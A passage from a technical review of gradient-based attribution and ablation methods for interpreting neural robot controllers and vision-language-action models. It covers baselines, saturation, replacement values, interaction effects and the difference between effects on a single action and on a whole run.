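Depth makes such noise more likely. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that the correlation between a plain ReLU network's gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. With two layers the correlation is 0.25, and with 24 it is about one in 17 million, so the gradient at one input gives almost no information about the gradient at another. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline greatly. In networks that also normalise each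 layer's activity, the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. These results apply to networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the noise. A controller with two hidden layers is therefore less at risk than a deep network that processes camera images.

Thresholds make gradient scores jump, even in shallow networks. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU that outputs zero until its input reaches 10. Just below 10, the gradient-times-input score is zero. At 10.1, the slope is 1, so the score is 10.1, although the output is only 0.1.

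The symptom in both cases is a score that jumps or changes sign between neighbouring control steps while the command changes smoothly. An analyst can also add noise the size of the sensor's error and see whether the ranking changes. SmoothGrad uses noise as a remedy, averaging the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the trade-off, which is that more noise makes the result more stable but less specific to the current reading.

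Integrated gradients works for both examples if the sum uses enough points. It scores the threshold unit correctly at 0.1. For the rippling function at $x = 0.5$, the correct score is 0.50, but a sum over 20 points gives 1.14 because 20 points are too few to capture the roughly 80 ripples on the path from zero. Comparing the total with the change in output reveals the error.

### Baselines

For many sensors, zero is a meaningful reading. With a baseline of zero, a level robot's roll signal gets zero attribution, even if that reading is why the controller keeps the hips still. A commanded speed of zero also gets zero attribution, although it is the command to stand still.

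For some sensors, a baseline of all zeros is an impossible reading, so it describes a state that the network never met in training. For example, some walking controllers receive the direction of gravity relative to the body as a three-dimensional vector of length 1. This vector is (0, 0, −1) when the robot is upright, and no orientation makes it (0, 0, 0).

The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. For example, a command might be $5g_x - 2g_z$, where $g_x$ and $g_z$ are the sideways and vertical parts of the gravity vector. If the robot tilts by 0.1 radians, $g_x$ is 0.100 and $g_z$ is −0.995. With a baseline of zero, the vertical part scores 1.99 and the sideways part scores 0.50. Using the upright vector as the baseline changes the vertical score to −0.01 and leaves the sideways score at 0.50. The function is linear, so the gradients are exact and the whole difference comes from the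 baseline.

Integrated gradients does not fix this, though the analyst must state a baseline to use it. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which changing the baseline from zero to the average input reversed the sign of most features' scores, for the same network and input. They consider this correct behaviour, since each baseline corresponds to a different question, and call it a failure only if researchers omit the baseline from their report or present the result as the one true attribution. That seems right, but the engineer still has to decide which question to ask.

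For image networks, the Google post recommends a neutral baseline, meaning an input for which the network's output is close to zero. This advice works poorly for motors because zero torque is not neutral for a standing robot, whose legs would give way. An ordinary posture from steady standing or walking is a more natural baseline.

Running the attribution with two defensible baselines shows how much the result depends on the baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) did this for networks that detect depression from electrical recordings of the brain. One baseline was zero, which stands for no signal. The other was random noise that matched the mean and variance of the training data but lacked a recording's pattern over time.

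### Shifts that change only the scores

Moving a signal's zero point changes its gradient-times-input score even if the controller behaves as before. Suppose one engineer measures a knee angle from a straight leg and another measures it from the standing pose, and each adjusts the biases in the network's first layer to match. The two controllers produce identical torques, but the knee angle gets a different score in each.

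Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, took a network that reads handwritten digits, shifted its pixel values from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0, and corrected the first layer so that every output stayed the same. Plain gradients did not change, but gradient-times-input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline did. Integrated gradients from a black image also stayed the same, because they defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which moved with the shift. They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image, again with a matching correction. This time integrated gradients changed with every baseline they tried, and the checkerboard appeared in the scores.

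SmoothGrad does not remove the problem if the score it averages has it. Integrated gradients avoids the problem if the analyst defines the baseline as a physical state, such as the standing pose, and converts it into each controller's units. Both controllers then have the same difference between reading and baseline, and the same gradients along the path. An analyst can test for the problem by re-expressing one signal with a different zero point, correcting the first layer to compensate, and recomputing the scores.

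### Gradients that fade through memory

Gradient scores for LSTMs are biased towards recent readings. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* also found this bias in a network trained on brain scans. The bias is an error only if the LSTM's memory still holds the older information.

Suppose a push writes the value 5 into a memory cell, the forget gate stays at 1 so the cell keeps that value, and the controller later outputs the tanh of it, which is 0.9999. The slope of tanh at 5 is only 0.00018, so the stored value scores 5 × 0.00018 = 0.0009, even though erasing it would change the output by 0.9999.

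Gradient scores are suspect if they fall at the same rate for every signal as readings get older. To check them, an analyst can replace one old reading with its baseline value, rerun the network from that step with the later readings unchanged, and compare the final commands. If the command changes a lot despite a tiny score, the network kept the information from that reading, and the score was tiny because the gradient faded.

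Integrated gradients partly fixes this problem. In this example it gives the stored value the full 0.9999, because the path from 0 to 5 includes the steep part of tanh. It does much worse when the network passes information through many saturated units in a row. *Input-Cell Attention* instead lets the memory cell attend to inputs from several time steps at once. This requires training a new network, so it can't be used to check an existing controller.

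### LSTMs with known answers

Researchers can set a network's weights by hand and so know in advance which inputs matter. Hao (2020) built four LSTMs this way in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, and all four solve their tasks perfectly. Two of them detect whether a string of the letters a to d contains an a somewhere before a b, a b before a c, a c before a d, or a d before a c. The counter network keeps running counts of letters and completed pairs in its memory cells. The automaton network stores a code for its current state, and its forget gate clears the cells at every step.

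To test the scores, Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter from a string and recomputed the scores, until no pair remained. A smaller deleted share is better, because with good scores Hao deletes the important letters early. The table gives the average share of letters deleted over 100 random strings.

| | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
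| Gradient-times-input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Zeroing one letter at a time | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Random deletion | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

On the automaton network, all three gradient methods and LRP did no better than chance. The plain gradient, gradient-times-input and LRP gave a score only to the last letter, and integrated gradients produced no recognisable pattern. On the counter network, only the plain gradient was at chance, and integrated gradients came close to the best possible result. Both networks give the same answers, so an analyst who saw only their outputs could not tell which network's scores to trust.

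Zeroing one letter at a time did best on the automaton network, but an input of all zeros reset that network to its starting state, so zeroing a letter also erased the effect of everything before it. Zeroing also did badly when letters were redundant. In the string "aacb", either a forms a pair with the b, so removing one a changes nothing. On the counter network, zeroing and gradient-times-input both gave the two a's a score of zero.

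Hao's most saturated network predicts the next closing bracket in a string, and all three gradient methods gave every input a score of zero. Exact integrated gradients cannot all be zero if the output differs from its baseline value. The output probably jumped so close to the start of the path that the numerical sum missed the jump. LRP did identify the matching bracket in this network.

Hao also made the counter network steadily more saturated. Gradient-times-input dropped to zero, while integrated gradients still gave scores when the setting that controls saturation was eight times higher. But these scores differed noticeably between networks with identical answers and almost identical counters, because integrated gradients also depends on the scaled-down inputs along its path, where such networks differ even though they agree on real strings.

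*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness with 14 hand-built networks that detect patterns of atoms in molecules. With one way of computing the final output, plain gradients and gradient-times-input failed. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms of the pattern above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks. In one of the exceptions, an atom outside the pattern outscored some of the atoms in it. Ablating that atom alone would have exposed the error, because varying it between zero and its actual value never changed the output. Its gradient was positive only partway along the integration path, where the values of all the atoms were increasing together.

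Matuszek and colleagues stress that hand-built networks show that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in trained ones. Passing the test with randomised weights, a common sanity check, does not rule out any of these errors, since Sarpong and Commey's survey lists all three gradient methods as passing it.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose three controllers each receive one signal, and each outputs 0 when the signal is 0 and 1 when the signal is 1. The first controller's output rises steadily. The second's reaches 1 when the signal is 0.5 and then stays flat. The third's overshoots to 1.5 and is falling when the signal reaches 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the signal a score of 1 in all three, because the score has to equal the total change in output. You therefore can't tell from the score alone whether increasing the signal slightly above 1 would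 raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a function is a sum of separate one-signal functions, each signal gets the same score as it would from its own function alone.

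The theorem concerns someone who uses a signal's score to decide between two possible behaviours near the current reading, such as a rising command and a flat one. Call the rule's guaranteed chance of detecting the flat behaviour its sensitivity, and its guaranteed chance of correctly recognising the rising behaviour its specificity. Each guarantee has to hold for every network that the person considers possible. Then

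$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

No rule based on the score can guarantee better results than tossing a coin. The proof shows that for any score and any behaviour near the current reading, some network has both that score and that behaviour. It requires that the possible networks include simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent, and that the baseline lie outside the range of readings in question.

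The scores could fail on some possible networks and still work on the ones training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were near chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

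Despite the theorem, the plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to a small enough change, and all the methods work on linear functions. The theorem is about readings near the current one, so it does not cover the effect of replacing a signal with its baseline value. Integrated gradients can still get that effect wrong, as it does with redundant signals, but the theorem does not imply that it must.

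*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves that scoring features in groups can succeed, which is another reason to score and ablate related sensors together.

The theorem also does not rule out rerunning the network with changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if there is a known limit on how steep the function can be, enough runs can detect whether an output depends on a feature, with no false alarms and as small a chance of a miss as the user wants. For ten features and a maximum slope of 1, about 20,000 runs have a better than 90 percent chance of detecting an output change of more than 1 percent when the features change by 5 percent. A walking controller that issues 50 commands a second runs its network that many times in less than seven minutes.

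## Designing the ablation

A network's first layer needs a number for every input signal at every step, so an experimenter who disables a signal has to supply a replacement value. The experimenter also has to decide how many signals or units to disable at once. Either choice can hide a large effect or create one unrelated to the information in the signal.

### The replacement value

A knee angle might swing between 0.6 and 1.4 radians in every stride and average 1.0. An ablation could replace it in at least six ways.

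| Replacement | What the controller receives | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 at every step | Matches what gradient-times-input estimates | This knee never reaches 0 in walking |
| Mean | 1.0 at every step | An ordinary angle | The knee seems to stay still while the robot walks |
| Gait-cycle average | The usual angle for that point in the stride | Keeps the rhythm and removes only departures from it | Still carries the timing of the stride |
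| Noise | Random angles with the usual mean and spread | Mostly ordinary angles | Jumps that no knee could make |
| Another run | The same knee's readings from a different rollout | Ordinary angles that change smoothly | Contradicts the other sensors |
| Shuffled recording | The knee's own readings in random order | Exactly the usual range of angles | Both jumps and contradictions |

For a replacement $r_i$, the gradient estimate of the change in the command is $(x_i - r_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. This equals gradient-times-input only when $r_i$ is zero.

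Replacing the knee sensor's reading with its gait-cycle average tests whether the controller uses the sensor to react to a stumble. It can't test whether the controller needs the sensor to keep time, because the average still carries timing information. If the experimenter works out the point in the stride from the robot's feet, the replacement also contains information about the current stride. Using a clock that runs at the usual stride rate avoids this problem.

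Adding noise to a sensor reading hides the reading and also sends false movements into the network. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) compares the gait of controllers for the Mini Pupper 2, a small four-legged robot, under increasing noise in the joint readings with their gait when those readings are set to zero. As the noise grew, the stepping rhythm of a feedforward controller became unstable much sooner than that of an LSTM. An LSTM can average noise out over several steps, whereas a network without memory passes it more or less directly to the motors, so the result need not mean that the feedforward controller relied more on its joint sensors. Zeroing adds no jitter, so running both tests helps to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of jitter.

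Random replacements give a different result on each draw. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one layer of a language model with that layer's outputs for 15 other prompts. On average, this removed almost all of the layer's direct contribution to the answer, but the effect varied widely between individual replacements. An experimenter who uses a knee recording from only one other rollout could easily get an unusual result.

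### Impossible readings

Suppose a controller computes a motor command from the knee angle $\theta$ as

$$0.1\,\theta + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.4 - \theta).$$

The angle never falls below 0.6 during walking, so the ReLU always outputs zero, which gave training no signal for adjusting the weight of 5. Replacing the angle with its mean changes the command by at most 0.04. Replacing it with zero switches the ReLU on and, when the true angle is 1.0, raises the command from 0.1 to 2.0. This large effect comes almost entirely from giving the network an angle that never occurred in training, not from losing the knee reading. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) make the general point in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that ablating a part pushes the network's activity outside its usual range rather than removing the part.

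For hidden units, zero can be a safer replacement than the mean. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated units in image classifiers and found that holding a unit at its mean did more damage than holding it at zero. They used zero for all their other ablations. A likely reason for the difference is that the networks used ReLUs, which output exactly zero for many inputs. A unit that outputs 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Zero is the more typical value for that unit, whereas the mean is more typical for the knee angle. A histogram of each signal or unit over normal rollouts shows which replacement is more typical.

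Ordinary values can still form an impossible combination. For example, the knee angle can't stay at 1.0 while the knee speed is 3 radians per second. Taking both values from the same moment of another run makes them consistent with each other, though perhaps not with the hip or the foot. The experimenter can also pick a moment when all the other signals were close to their present values. The ablation then removes only the information missing from the other signals, so it measures how much the knee sensor adds to them, and the effect will usually be smaller.

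Unrealistic replacements are more likely to create an effect than to hide one, so a finding of no effect is fairly safe even with a crude replacement. Guan and colleagues tested their humanoid's depth input by setting every depth value to −0.5, then to +0.5, and then to a pattern that alternated between the two. None of these inputs resembles real ground, but they all left the action unchanged, so it is hard to argue that ordinary depth readings influenced it at those moments.

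If the ablation has an effect, the experimenter can record the hidden units' activations during the ablation and compare them with their range in normal rollouts. If many units fall outside that range, this suggests that the network is reacting to unrealistic replacement values. Repeating the ablation with a different kind of replacement is another check that takes little extra work.

### How much to remove at once

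Ablating one signal at a time is simple, but it misses any signal that has a substitute. Ablating a whole sensor group, such as all 12 joint angles, accounts for substitutes within the group but doesn't show which member mattered. The coarsest ablations can still test the procedure. Guan and colleagues zeroed all 82 of their robot's body and command inputs together. If an action stays the same after a change that large, the experimenter should suspect a fault in the code before concluding anything about the controller.

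Ablating features one at a time can understate the effect of removing several together. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a large vision-language-action model that controls robot arms. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the first layer of the part that processes images and text, zeroing a single feature lowered the success rate by an average of 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on how they chose the feature. Sixteen such losses would add up to between 11 and 35 points, but zeroing 16 random features together lowered success by an average of 46 points across four sets of tasks. In one set, success fell from 98 percent to 8 percent.

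For a pair of signals, the extra effect of removing both is the interaction

$$I_{ab} = \Delta_{ab} - \Delta_a - \Delta_b,$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the damage from ablating $a$ alone, $\Delta_b$ the damage from ablating $b$ alone, and $\Delta_{ab}$ the damage from ablating both. If either of two signals is enough to produce a command of 1, the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. If the command needs both of them, each single ablation already removes everything and the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. A positive value therefore points to substitutes and a negative one to signals that only work together.

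Testing all pairs soon becomes too expensive, and substitutes can come in threes or fours. Shah and colleagues instead ablate random sets and estimate each member's effect from the results. If $S$ is the ablated set, they fit the model

$$\text{output} \approx b + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i$$

by linear regression, and $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of part $i$. The method works because each part is missing from some runs and present in others, with many different combinations of the remaining parts.

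The size of the random sets affects the measured effects. For example, if the command is $\min(1, a + b) + 0.3c$ and all three signals are 1, single ablations to zero give effects of 0 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 0.3 for $c$, because $a$ and $b$ each matter only when the other is missing. If the experimenter disables each signal independently in half of the runs, the regression gives 0.5 each for $a$ and $b$ and 0.3 for $c$. If each signal is disabled in only a tenth of the runs, $a$ and $b$ get 0.1 each and $c$ ranks first again. Larger sets reveal more substitutes than small ones, which behave much like single ablations, but they also push the network further from normal operation.

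Shah and colleagues tested the method on three image classifiers. In the smallest, they ran 50,000 ablations for each image, each on a new random 10 percent of the 2,306 filters. In all three networks and for every set size they tried, the regression predicted the effect of ablating new random sets better than single ablations or a gradient estimate did. A controller with 176 input signals needs far fewer runs, but at least 177, because the regression has to estimate 176 contributions and the constant $b$. Rush and colleagues used random ablation to find seven memory cells in their walking robot's controller.

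### Two encoders, shuffled separately and together

When only two parts are in question, an experimenter can test every combination. Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, with controllers that make a humanoid robot copy recordings of people and a four-legged robot copy recordings of a dog. Each controller has two encoders, which are smaller networks that summarise the last fraction of a second of the recording. The wavelet encoder extracts repeating patterns such as a gait, and the variational encoder captures movement that does not repeat.

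They ran 1,000 simulated robots in parallel, each copying a different motion or a different part of one. At every control step, they shuffled one encoder's outputs among the robots, so each robot received a genuine output from another robot's motion. They tested all four combinations of intact and shuffled encoders for 10,000 steps each and repeated the test with five random seeds. The table gives the average tracking errors.

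| Shuffled | Humanoid, joint angles (rad) | Four-legged, joint angles (rad) | Four-legged, body velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2035 | 0.1047 | 0.2640 |
| Variational encoder | 0.2225 | 0.1087 | 0.2923 |
| Wavelet encoder | 0.2036 | 0.1466 | 0.4129 |
| Both | 0.2224 | 0.1526 | 0.4825 |

The humanoid's controller ignored its wavelet encoder. Shuffling it made no difference, whether or not the variational encoder was intact. The four-legged robot's controller relied mostly on the wavelet encoder. To put a number on each encoder's share, Heyrman and colleagues averaged the effect of shuffling it with the other one intact and the effect with the other one shuffled. For the wavelet encoder and the four-legged robot's joint angles, this is

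$$\tfrac12\big[(0.1466 - 0.1047) + (0.1526 - 0.1087)\big] = 0.0429.$$

The variational encoder's share is 0.0050, and the two shares add up to the total increase of 0.0479. This average is the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based.

The velocity column shows an interaction between the encoders. Shuffling them one at a time raised the error by 0.0283 and 0.1489, or 0.1772 in total, but shuffling both together raised it by 0.2185. Each encoder could partly substitute for the other, so the single ablations understated the joint effect by about a fifth.

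Even with a design this thorough, the encoders' ranking depends on the outcome measured. For the four-legged robot's turning rate, the variational encoder had the larger share. The percentage of runs without a failure rose from 90 with both encoders intact to 99 with both shuffled, perhaps because a robot that follows the recording less closely also attempts fewer movements that could make it fall.

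Some of the tracking error may also come from the shuffling itself. Each encoder output was realistic, but a new shuffle at every step made the outputs jump from one motion to another 50 times a second. Swapping the outputs once at the start of a run and keeping the swap would avoid these jumps. The controllers also still received the latest frame of the recording directly, so the "both shuffled" condition did not completely remove the reference motion. Heyrman and colleagues tested one trained controller per robot, and another training run might produce a controller that relies on the other encoder. A humanoid controller trained with only the wavelet encoder tracked almost as well as the full one, so the wavelet encoder could do the job even though the full controller ignored it.

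### Units with spares and substitutes

Control networks often have more units than their task requires. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained controllers with 400 units in the first hidden layer and 300 in the second for three tasks: balancing an upright pole on a moving cart, swinging up a hanging pole on a cart and then balancing it, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart. They zeroed a block of neighbouring units for a whole run, then moved the block along by 10 units and repeated the run.

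Zeroing a block of 30 percent of the balancing controller's first layer did not reduce its performance, wherever the block was placed. Zeroing 30 percent of the second layer ruined nearly every run. In the two swing-up tasks, most first-layer ablations reduced performance. A few ablations in these tasks increased the reward, possibly because some units work against each other.

Meyes and colleagues suggest that when an ablation does no harm, the zeroed units may have been idle or other units may have carried the same information. The sliding block is a poor way to tell these explanations apart because the order of units in such a layer is arbitrary. Two units that can replace each other may be 200 places apart and never fall into the same block, whereas a random set can include both.

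The training method also matters. Many networks learn with dropout, which silences a random share of the units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues found that such networks lost very little accuracy on their training data until the ablated share exceeded the share silenced in training. Ablating 10 percent of the units in a controller trained with 20 percent dropout therefore mostly confirms that dropout worked. Morcos and colleagues also found that how strongly a unit favours one class of image is a poor guide to its importance. In one network, the correlation between this preference and the damage from ablating the unit was 0.095, and in another it was negative.

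Later layers can also make up for a loss while the network is running. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. When they ablated one attention layer, a type of layer that carries information between words, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. In their main example, layer 20 partly made up for layer 18. Some late layers that normally reduce the leading answer's score also reduced it less after the ablation. They call this the Hydra effect. They had trained the model without dropout, so compensation can develop without any training that rewards it.

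Ablation understates a unit's contribution when later units compensate for its loss. If a unit adds 0.6 to a command and a later unit supplies 0.5 in its absence, the ablation shows a change of only 0.1. The experimenter can repeat the ablation while holding all later units at their values from the intact run. Only the unit's direct path to the output then changes, and the result is 0.6. The 0.6 measures the unit's direct contribution, and the 0.1 measures the net effect of removing it. It is uncertain how far the compensation seen in language models carries over to robots. A walking controller with three hidden layers has few later layers that could compensate, though a large vision-language-action model has many.

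Ablating memory needs particular care because it can disable more than stored information. When Guan and colleagues set their humanoid's memory to zero before every step, they also switched off the part of the calculation that combines memory with new input. Either loss could have caused the falls that followed.

### Camera images

Blanking out a patch of a camera image creates a scene that could not exist. Atrey and colleagues call such a change a distortion, because it alters the pixels but not the state of the game that produced them. They recommend changing the game's state and rendering a new image from it. They did this with ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object.

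Atrey and colleagues first restated claims based on saliency maps as hypotheses that an experiment could refute. In Breakout, the claim was that high scores on the bricks show that the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball there. They mirrored the bricks alone, then mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, keeping their relative positions the same. They also slid the bricks sideways by various distances. They recomputed three kinds of saliency map, one based on gradients, one on blurring and one on masking whole objects. The high scores did not move with the tunnel, even when the bricks, ball and paddle were mirrored together. Therefore, neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle can explain the original map.

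People inferred from the map that the agent's play depends on the tunnel. An experimenter could test this by filling the tunnel with bricks and seeing whether the paddle moves differently.

Changing the scene can also unintentionally alter something else that matters, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, moving a cup on a robot's table also moves its shadow and may put the cup out of reach. If the robot then fails, the failure is weak evidence about whether its controller was using the cup's appearance.

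Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, removed objects from games. An agent playing Super Mario Bros moved left to avoid a carnivorous plant, but jumped right when they removed the plant. In a racing game, the agent accelerated when they removed the car ahead. These are single examples, but each links a recognisable object to a particular change in action.

Often the experimenter has only recorded images and must paint over the object. Zuo and colleagues compared four kinds of fill in Super Mario Bros. One measure was how well adding the highlighted pixels back to a covered image restored the agent's chosen action. The score was 67.5 percent when they covered the image with the game's background, 56.9 percent with a blurred copy, 54.5 percent with the average colour and 51.7 percent with black. When they deleted the highlighted pixels instead, black gave the best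 result. They retrained their explanation method for each fill, so the differences do not come from the test alone. Still, the differences are large enough that scores from different fills should not be compared.

### A masking score for vision-language-action models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, applied random-set ablation to the camera images of $\pi_{0.5}$. The model receives three camera views, each divided into 16 by 16 patches. At a recorded moment, they blurred a random selection of patches, reran the model and measured the squared change in the action. They did this with 100 random masks. A patch's score is roughly the average change over the masks that blurred it.

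Ablating all 768 patches separately would take 768 runs of the model for each moment, so using 100 masks saves considerable computation. The masks still take 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for one ordinary run, so the score can't be used while the robot moves.

Zhang and colleagues then calculated what share of the highest-scoring image regions lay on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. Across 41 simulated tasks, with 25 attempts per task and five random seeds, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so the model failed more often on tasks where its actions depended on irrelevant parts of the image. When they altered the irrelevant regions, the change in the score map had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.78 with the change in the action, depending on the type of alteration, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for maps based on the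 model's attention weights.

The correlation of −0.77 probably overstates how well the score predicts failure, because it is the strongest result from five ways of defining "highest-scoring". The model had also trained on 18 of the 41 tasks. It succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on those and 24 percent on the others, so the correlation may partly reflect the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A correlation within the unfamiliar tasks alone would be more convincing.

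Two details are worth checking before copying the method. Zhang and colleagues set the masking parameter to 0.3, but describe it both as the probability of keeping a patch and as the share of patches masked. The masks therefore blur either 70 or 30 percent of the image, and the number of substitutes they can reveal depends on which. To compute the score, they also divide by the expected number of masks that blur a patch instead of the actual number. If each mask blurs 30 percent of the patches, the actual number typically varies by about 15 percent by chance, and the scores vary with it. Subtracting the average change when the patch is visible from the average change when it is blurred would remove most of this variation.

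### Damage or a specific role

An ablation can do so much damage that it reveals almost nothing about the ablated part. Jin and colleagues studied features in the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that produces movements. They ranked the features by how active each was during a task, by how active it was around events such as a grasp, and by how sharply its activity changed at those events. They then zeroed one top-ranked feature at a time, in four layers. Success fell from 96 percent to below 1 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of ranking and layer, and to 15 percent in the other. These drops are little evidence that the features control grasping in particular, because any damage that kept the robot from moving properly would also stop it from grasping.

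As a control, Jin and colleagues ablated randomly chosen features. Success stayed between 73 and 96 percent, so the top-ranked features did matter more than most. But two of the rankings favour highly active features, and zeroing a highly active feature changes the layer more. To allow for this, they weakened a selected feature to 60 percent of its strength in the last layer they studied, and compared the result with equally large changes in other directions. Success was 99 percent with no change, 77 percent after weakening the feature, 79.5 percent after an equal change along one of the layer's main directions of variation, and 89 percent after an equal change along a random direction. Much of the damage came from the size of the change rather than the particular feature.

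They also selected 30 features from events in particular tasks and weakened each one to 70 percent, because zeroing would have stopped everything. Success fell by 24.0 percentage points on the feature's own task and by 26.9 points on a different task. The features were evidently part of general arm control, and the ranking had not identified task-specific features.

The ablation code can also cause damage. In OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, Jin and colleagues replaced a middle layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without disabling any feature. The reconstruction captured 99.9 percent of the variation in the layer, yet the success rate fell from 68 percent to zero. For their ablations, they therefore kept the original activity and added only the difference between the reconstructions with and without the feature. Running any controller with the ablation code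 on but nothing ablated reveals this kind of fault.

Slightly changing a feature's strength can be more informative than zeroing it. In one bowl-placing task, amplifying one feature by half made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 attempts. That feature came from the random control group, not from any of the rankings.

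## Measuring the effect on one action or on a whole run

A gradient score estimates how one reading affects one output at one moment, with all other readings fixed. An ablation held through a rollout changes the first action, which moves the robot differently, so the controller then receives readings that never occurred in the intact run. A score can therefore be accurate for a single action but fail to match the ablation's effect on the whole run.

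### Two measurements

To measure the change in action, the experimenter records a rollout of the intact controller, takes the readings and memory $s_t$ stored at step $t$, replaces signal $i$, and runs the network once more. If $s_t^{(i)}$ is the state with the replacement and $\pi$ is the command the network computes, the change is

$$\Delta_i(t) = \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_t^{(i)}).$$

The recorded run itself stays as it was, so each measurement starts from an undisturbed state.

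To measure the change in outcome, the experimenter keeps the signal disabled from start to finish and compares complete runs:

$$O_i = J(\text{intact}) - J(\text{ablated}).$$

Here $J$ is task performance averaged over many runs, such as the success rate or the mean return, where a run's return is its total reward.

The change in action is a test of the score itself, because gradient-times-input is an estimate of $\Delta_i(t)$ when the input is replaced with zero. An engineer can use the change in outcome, $O_i$, to test a conclusion drawn from the score, such as that the robot can walk without its roll sensor. The score is not an estimate of $O_i$, so if ablating a low-scoring sensor greatly reduces success, the gradient may still have been calculated correctly, but the low score is not a good enough reason to remove the sensor.

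If a replacement leaves both the action and the memory exactly the same at every step of a simulated run, the ablated run is identical to the intact one, and so is its outcome. A change in either at any step may or may not change the outcome.

### How feedback changes the result

Suppose $x$ is a robot's deviation from its intended posture, and at every step

$$x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t - a_t, \qquad a_t = 0.1\,x_t.$$

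The deviation grows by 5 percent a step without any action and shrinks by 5 percent a step with the controller working.

At $x = 0.1$ the action is 0.01. Gradient-times-input is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, and zeroing the controller's reading of $x$ changes the action by 0.01, so the score matches the ablation exactly, though both are small. Over 100 steps, however, the deviation shrinks to 0.6 percent of its starting value with the controller intact, but grows about 131-fold, from 0.1 to 13, with the reading zeroed. If the robot falls when the deviation reaches 1, the ablated controller lets it fall after 48 steps, which is just under a second at 50 commands a second.

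Feedback can also correct a large change in action. Suppose a second signal adds 0.5 to the action for one step, when a foot touches the ground. Removing it changes that action by 0.5, which is 50 times the earlier change, and shifts the deviation by the same amount. But the controller still receives $x$, so the shift shrinks by 5 percent a step and reaches 0.003 after 100 steps. The change in action therefore ranks the second signal far above $x$, even though the robot can do without the second signal and can't do without $x$.

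The effect on a whole run also depends on how long the signal lasts. If the second signal always added 0.5, removing it would push the robot in the same direction at every step, and the deviation would settle 10 units from its intact value, where the 5 percent correction equals the missing 0.5. A controller that easily corrects for a single wrong action may not fully correct for a small error repeated at every step.

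### Growth and correction in robot arms

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how often feedback corrects an error in simulated robot arms that had learned by imitating demonstrations. At each of many states, Goyal added an error to the next movement command, about as large as the controller's own typical error, and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed arms over the next 24 steps. The arm either replayed its remaining commands or followed a new command that the controller chose at every step, which allowed the controller to react. Goyal counted an error as growing if the fitted rate would at least double it over the 24 steps, and as shrinking if the rate would at least halve it.

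Even when the controller could react, errors clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 states per task, compared with hundreds of states where they did not. Reacting often stopped an error from growing but almost never turned growth into clear shrinking. Most of these controllers were trained on demonstrations without deliberate disturbances, so their training data included few examples of recovery. A walking controller that was pushed during training may shrink errors more often.

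When Goyal replayed demonstrations of a lifting task, errors grew at 70 percent of states over 8 steps but at only 21 percent over 24, because the gap in position opened quickly and then levelled off. Following a robot for only a fraction of a second after an ablation can therefore exaggerate how unstable it is, and a gap in position does not necessarily mean that the task fails.

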